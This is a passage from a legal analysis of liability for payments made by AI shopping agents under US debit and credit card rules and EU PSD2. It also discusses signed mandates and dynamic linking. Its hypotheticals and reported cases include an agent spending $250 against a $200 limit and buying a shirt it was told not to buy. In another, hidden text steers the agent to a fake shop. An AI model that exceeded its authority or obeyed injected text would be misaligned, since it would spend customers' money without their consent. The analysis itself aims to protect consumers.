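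The rule makes an exception when a customer gives someone a card or login, which it calls an access device. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, says that if that person exceeds their authority, the customer is "fully liable" unless the customer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A customer who lends a brother a debit card to buy $200 shoes therefore has no claim against the bank if the brother spends $250.

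It is unclear whether an AI agent is in the brother's position, because the rule refers to "a person". In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit called Comet's Assistant a tool and not a person, though only under an anti-hacking law. If a court applied that reasoning here, the customer would have used a tool to initiate the transfer, so the transfer would not be unauthorised. If the court instead treated the company behind the agent as the person, the exception could apply because the customer gave that company access. Either way, the customer would probably bear the loss.

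The customer's best reply is that approving a payment token for one shop and up to $200 arguably gives the agent access to that amount and no more, unlike lending it a card. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, treats it as an open question whether a customer has "provided" an access device to an agent.

The law is much clearer about stolen credentials. If a hacker steals a card number from a company the customer had shared it with and uses it, the transfer is unauthorised. The same is true if a criminal tricks the customer into revealing a login and uses it. The bank can't make the customer bear more of the loss for being careless.

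Banks also can't use their terms to remove these protections, because federal law forbids any agreement that waives the customer's rights under the electronic transfer rules. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November that major US banks were warning customers about their financial responsibility for agents' errors. California is examining whether banks' terms unfairly shift such losses to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). A term that makes customers responsible for an agent they gave access to may simply restate the exception, but a term that also covered a hacker's transfers would be invalid.

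### Credit cards in the US

Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cap does not apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority is what an outsider could reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct that the person was allowed to do, even if the cardholder had privately set a lower limit.

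The Consumer Bankers Association considers it "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent buy things gives it this kind of authority. As with debit cards, the issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. The major card networks go further than the law by promising that cardholders won't be liable for unauthorised transactions.

Credit card customers have a second protection that doesn't depend on whether the agent had authority. Regulation Z treats a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver "as agreed" as a billing error. The customer can dispute it by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Regulation E's list of errors has no equivalent for debit cards, though the card networks' chargeback rules often help.

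### Approval of the exact amount in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment made without the customer's consent is unauthorised, and the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login, and more if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank could argue that giving an agent a banking password was grossly negligent, which is another reason to keep passwords from agents.

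PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must supply two of three kinds of proof: something they know (e.g. a password), something they have (e.g. a phone) and something they are (e.g. a fingerprint). For online purchases, the authentication must "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee".

Under the technical standards for strong authentication, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the customer sees the amount and the payee, and the approval produces a code tied to both. According to Article 5, "any change to the amount or the payee" invalidates the code. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently.

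A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. PSD2 still governs agents' payments because the new rules have a transition period of well over a year. Under the agreement, banks will have to refund customers tricked by a criminal posing as their bank, provided the customers report the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks will also be liable for losses if they fail to take adequate measures against fraud.

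### The $200 limit in three disputes

Suppose the customer has allowed the agent to spend up to $200 on gold sneakers (or €200, for a European customer). Three things could go wrong, and these are the likely outcomes between the customer and the bank:

| What the agent does | US debit card | US credit card | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 250 | The customer probably pays | Unclear | The bank refunds the customer, if the consent covered no more than 200 |
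| Pays 199 for the wrong item | The customer pays | The customer pays, unless the issuer offers extra cover | The customer pays, but can usually return the item |
| Pays 199 to a fraudulent shop that sends nothing | Unclear | The customer can dispute the charge as a billing error | The customer probably pays, if the approval covered that shop |

#### $250 against a $200 limit

With a US credit card, who bears the loss may depend on who could see the limit. If the $200 limit was only in the customer's chat with the agent, the shop saw an agent with a working card and could reasonably believe it had authority to spend $250. A company that received a signed limit would have a weaker argument. But AP2 sends the limit to the credential provider and not to the shop, so the shop could still argue that the agent appeared authorised. Hiding the limit from the shop gets the customer a better price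 but may make this dispute harder for the customer to win.

It is also unclear how much of the payment would count as unauthorised. If it is the whole $250, the customer owes at most $50 and gets back at least $200. If it is only the excess, then

$250 − $200 = $50

and the legal cap of $50 could leave the customer paying all of it. The card network's no-liability promise would then be worth more than the law. A customer who keeps the shoes has also received a benefit, which weakens any claim of unauthorised use. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account, and lost for this reason.

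The customer's case is stronger in the EU because consent to spend €200 is not consent to spend €250. If the bank had linked its approval code to €199 or €200, the code would not have worked for €250.

A bank or wallet that held the signed $200 limit and still released $250 would have made a mistake of its own. A US customer could argue that the payment was an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E also lists as an error. No court seems to have tested this argument, but it is stronger than claiming that the bank should have enforced a limit it never received.

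#### $199 for the wrong item

In the clearest case, the agent exceeds its authority but the amount and the shop are right, and the customer usually bears the loss. The bank has carried out the payment correctly, and the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. In most US states, software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what it did, so the customer can't easily escape the order on the grounds that no person read it.

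Returning the sneakers is the practical solution. The pair in AP2's example comes with 30-day returns. EU customers can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. They may have to pay the return postage, though, and usually can't return goods made to their specifications.

If the shop refuses a return, the customer could try to recover the $199 from the company behind the agent. A human agent has a legal duty to stay within the customer's instructions and act loyally, but whether a software provider owes the same duty is unsettled. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many customers would bring such small claims, because legal costs are high and providers' terms often require arbitration and rule out class actions.

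A card issuer can offer to cover the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider that protected customers against incorrect AI purchases. This gives American Express a reason to check which agents its customers use. Other issuers could offer the same protection without a change in the law.

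#### $199 to a fraudulent shop

Suppose hidden text causes the agent to order from a fake shop that never delivers. A credit card customer has a clear remedy whether or not the agent had authority, because non-delivery is a billing error.

A US debit card customer has to show that the transfer was unauthorised. In the CFPB's fraud examples, a criminal obtains the customer's card or login and then makes the payment. Here the agent keeps the card details and makes the payment itself, so the case looks more like one where a fraudster persuades the customer to send money. The customer could argue that the attacker had taken control of the agent and so initiated the payment, as a hacker would with a stolen phone. That argument seems stronger if the hidden text ordered the agent to pay than if it only made a false claim about the shoes.

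In the EU, who bears the loss depends mainly on which payee the customer approved. If the customer approved a payment to one named shop and the agent paid another, the customer did not consent to the payment. If the customer accepted a fake shop's name on the approval screen, the payment is probably authorised, despite the shop's deception. The new right to a refund after bank impersonation would not help, because the criminal posed as a shop rather than a bank.

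### What a signed mandate proves

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Aashis Luitel, Fortune, 2026) describes an agent told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The customer may have approved the agent's access to the account weeks earlier, and that access still works at checkout.

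Luitel wants a signed record that connects the customer's account, the particular agent and the task. It would include limits for that task, a check before each action, and links between the companies' records that reveal any later changes to them. AP2's mandates and receipts already provide much of this for payments.

These records are most useful in the $250 dispute, where a mandate with a $200 maximum proves that the agent exceeded its authority and identifies a company that should have stopped the payment. They also help when the agent pays a shop that isn't on the customer's list.

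In the wrong-item dispute, the mandates help the bank instead. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a $199 payment under a valid $200 limit is good evidence of that. The evidence is weaker if the agent's company signed for the customer.

The customer's original request would be better evidence against the agent's provider. If the customer asked for red shoes and the provider's software created a mandate for blue ones, the request would show that the provider made the mistake. AP2 version 0.2 has no standard field for the request. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the request, translate it into limits that other companies can enforce, and show those limits to the customer before the agent starts. The provider could also put a salted hash of the request in the mandate. This would prevent the provider from changing the request later without detection, and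 would keep others from reading it unless there was a dispute.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for a user under documented, limited and revocable authority to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also have the US standards agency NIST identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the outcome across every company involved.

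Lawmakers or card networks have to choose a rule for who pays when a purchase was within the agent's limits but unwanted, because even a perfect record wouldn't settle that question. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate federal action is unlikely and suggests private network rules that would also bind agent developers and merchants. Such rules could, for example, require the agent's provider to refund a purchase that contradicts the recorded request, which would give providers a financial reason to make their agents harder to mislead.

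### Whether a limit approved in advance satisfies dynamic linking

The EU's rule on exact amounts conflicts with the purpose of an open mandate, which is to let the customer leave before anyone knows the final price. This conflict is already a practical one, since Mastercard, Worldline and ING have completed a live agent payment carried out entirely in Europe, according to Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*.

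Read literally, the standards rule out a general €200 ceiling. The code has to be specific to the amount the customer agreed to, and "up to €200" covers €199, €150 and every other amount below the limit. A mandate that lets the agent pick any shop also fails because there is no specific payee. However, the standards contain several special cases that might cover some agent purchases:

- **Blocked funds:** When the final price of a card purchase is unknown, as at a hotel, the customer can approve an exact amount for the bank to block. A customer could approve a €200 block for one named shoe shop, which would then charge €199. This fits the sneakers fairly well, but not a search across many shops.
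- **Batches:** One approval can cover several payments if the code is specific to their total and to the named payees. This suits a list of known bills, but not a €1,000 budget for a year of purchases whose prices nobody knows yet.
- **Trusted payees:** The customer can give the bank a list of trusted payees, using strong authentication to create it. The bank may then skip strong authentication for payments to them. This closely resembles AP2's list of allowed payees.
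- **Small payments:** The bank may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, within limits on the running total or the number of payments. This would cover many ten-cent reports but no sneakers.

The last two are exemptions that the bank may choose to apply, and the customer can't insist on them. A bank that skips strong authentication takes on more of the loss if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, so it has good reason to refuse these exemptions for agents it doesn't know.

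The purchase might also count as a payment that the merchant initiates, like a subscription charge. The customer authenticates once at setup, and the merchant collects later payments without asking again. If the customer did not approve an exact amount and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected, they have eight weeks to ask for a refund. A customer charged €250 against a €200 limit would have a strong claim. But an AP2 agent chooses when to buy and signs each payment for the customer, so a regulator might well conclude that the customer's side initiated it.

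The blocked-funds rule is therefore the best legal basis for a single purchase from a known shop, and listing the shop as a trusted payee is the best basis for repeated purchases. For anything broader, the safest option under current law is to send the customer's phone a request that shows €199 and the shop's name. This satisfies dynamic linking, but the customer has to be available to approve it. Regulators could clarify whether a signed maximum is specific enough if it also names the payee and expires quickly.

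Dynamic linking ties an approval to the amount and the payee but not to the goods, so an approval for €199 to the right shop is equally valid for the gold sneakers and for a pair in the wrong size.

### How much the bank should see

The six banks want safeguards for customer data and a record that runs from the customer's request to the outcome. These aims are compatible for disputes because AP2's hashes let the bank wait for a complaint before asking for the order.

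Fraud detection is harder to reconcile with privacy, since the bank has to decide before the money moves. Letting the bank see what is being bought would help it stop some mistaken purchases, but would reduce every customer's privacy. It might also give the bank more responsibility, because a bank that had the customer's request and approved an order that plainly contradicted it would find it harder to deny responsibility for the mistake.

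Some of the most useful facts reveal little about the customer. Without a description of the goods, the bank could still learn that an agent made the purchase, which company runs the agent, whether the customer approved the final order or only a limit, and whether the shop is on the customer's list. The banks have asked for an agent's involvement to be disclosed, and this is the easiest of their proposals to justify.

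For the contents of the order, a better approach is to have ordinary code on the customer's phone compare the order with the limits and send the bank only the result. The bank would learn that the order matched the customer's product codes without seeing the codes. Vague requests would still need a person's judgement, so the phone can ask the customer about those.
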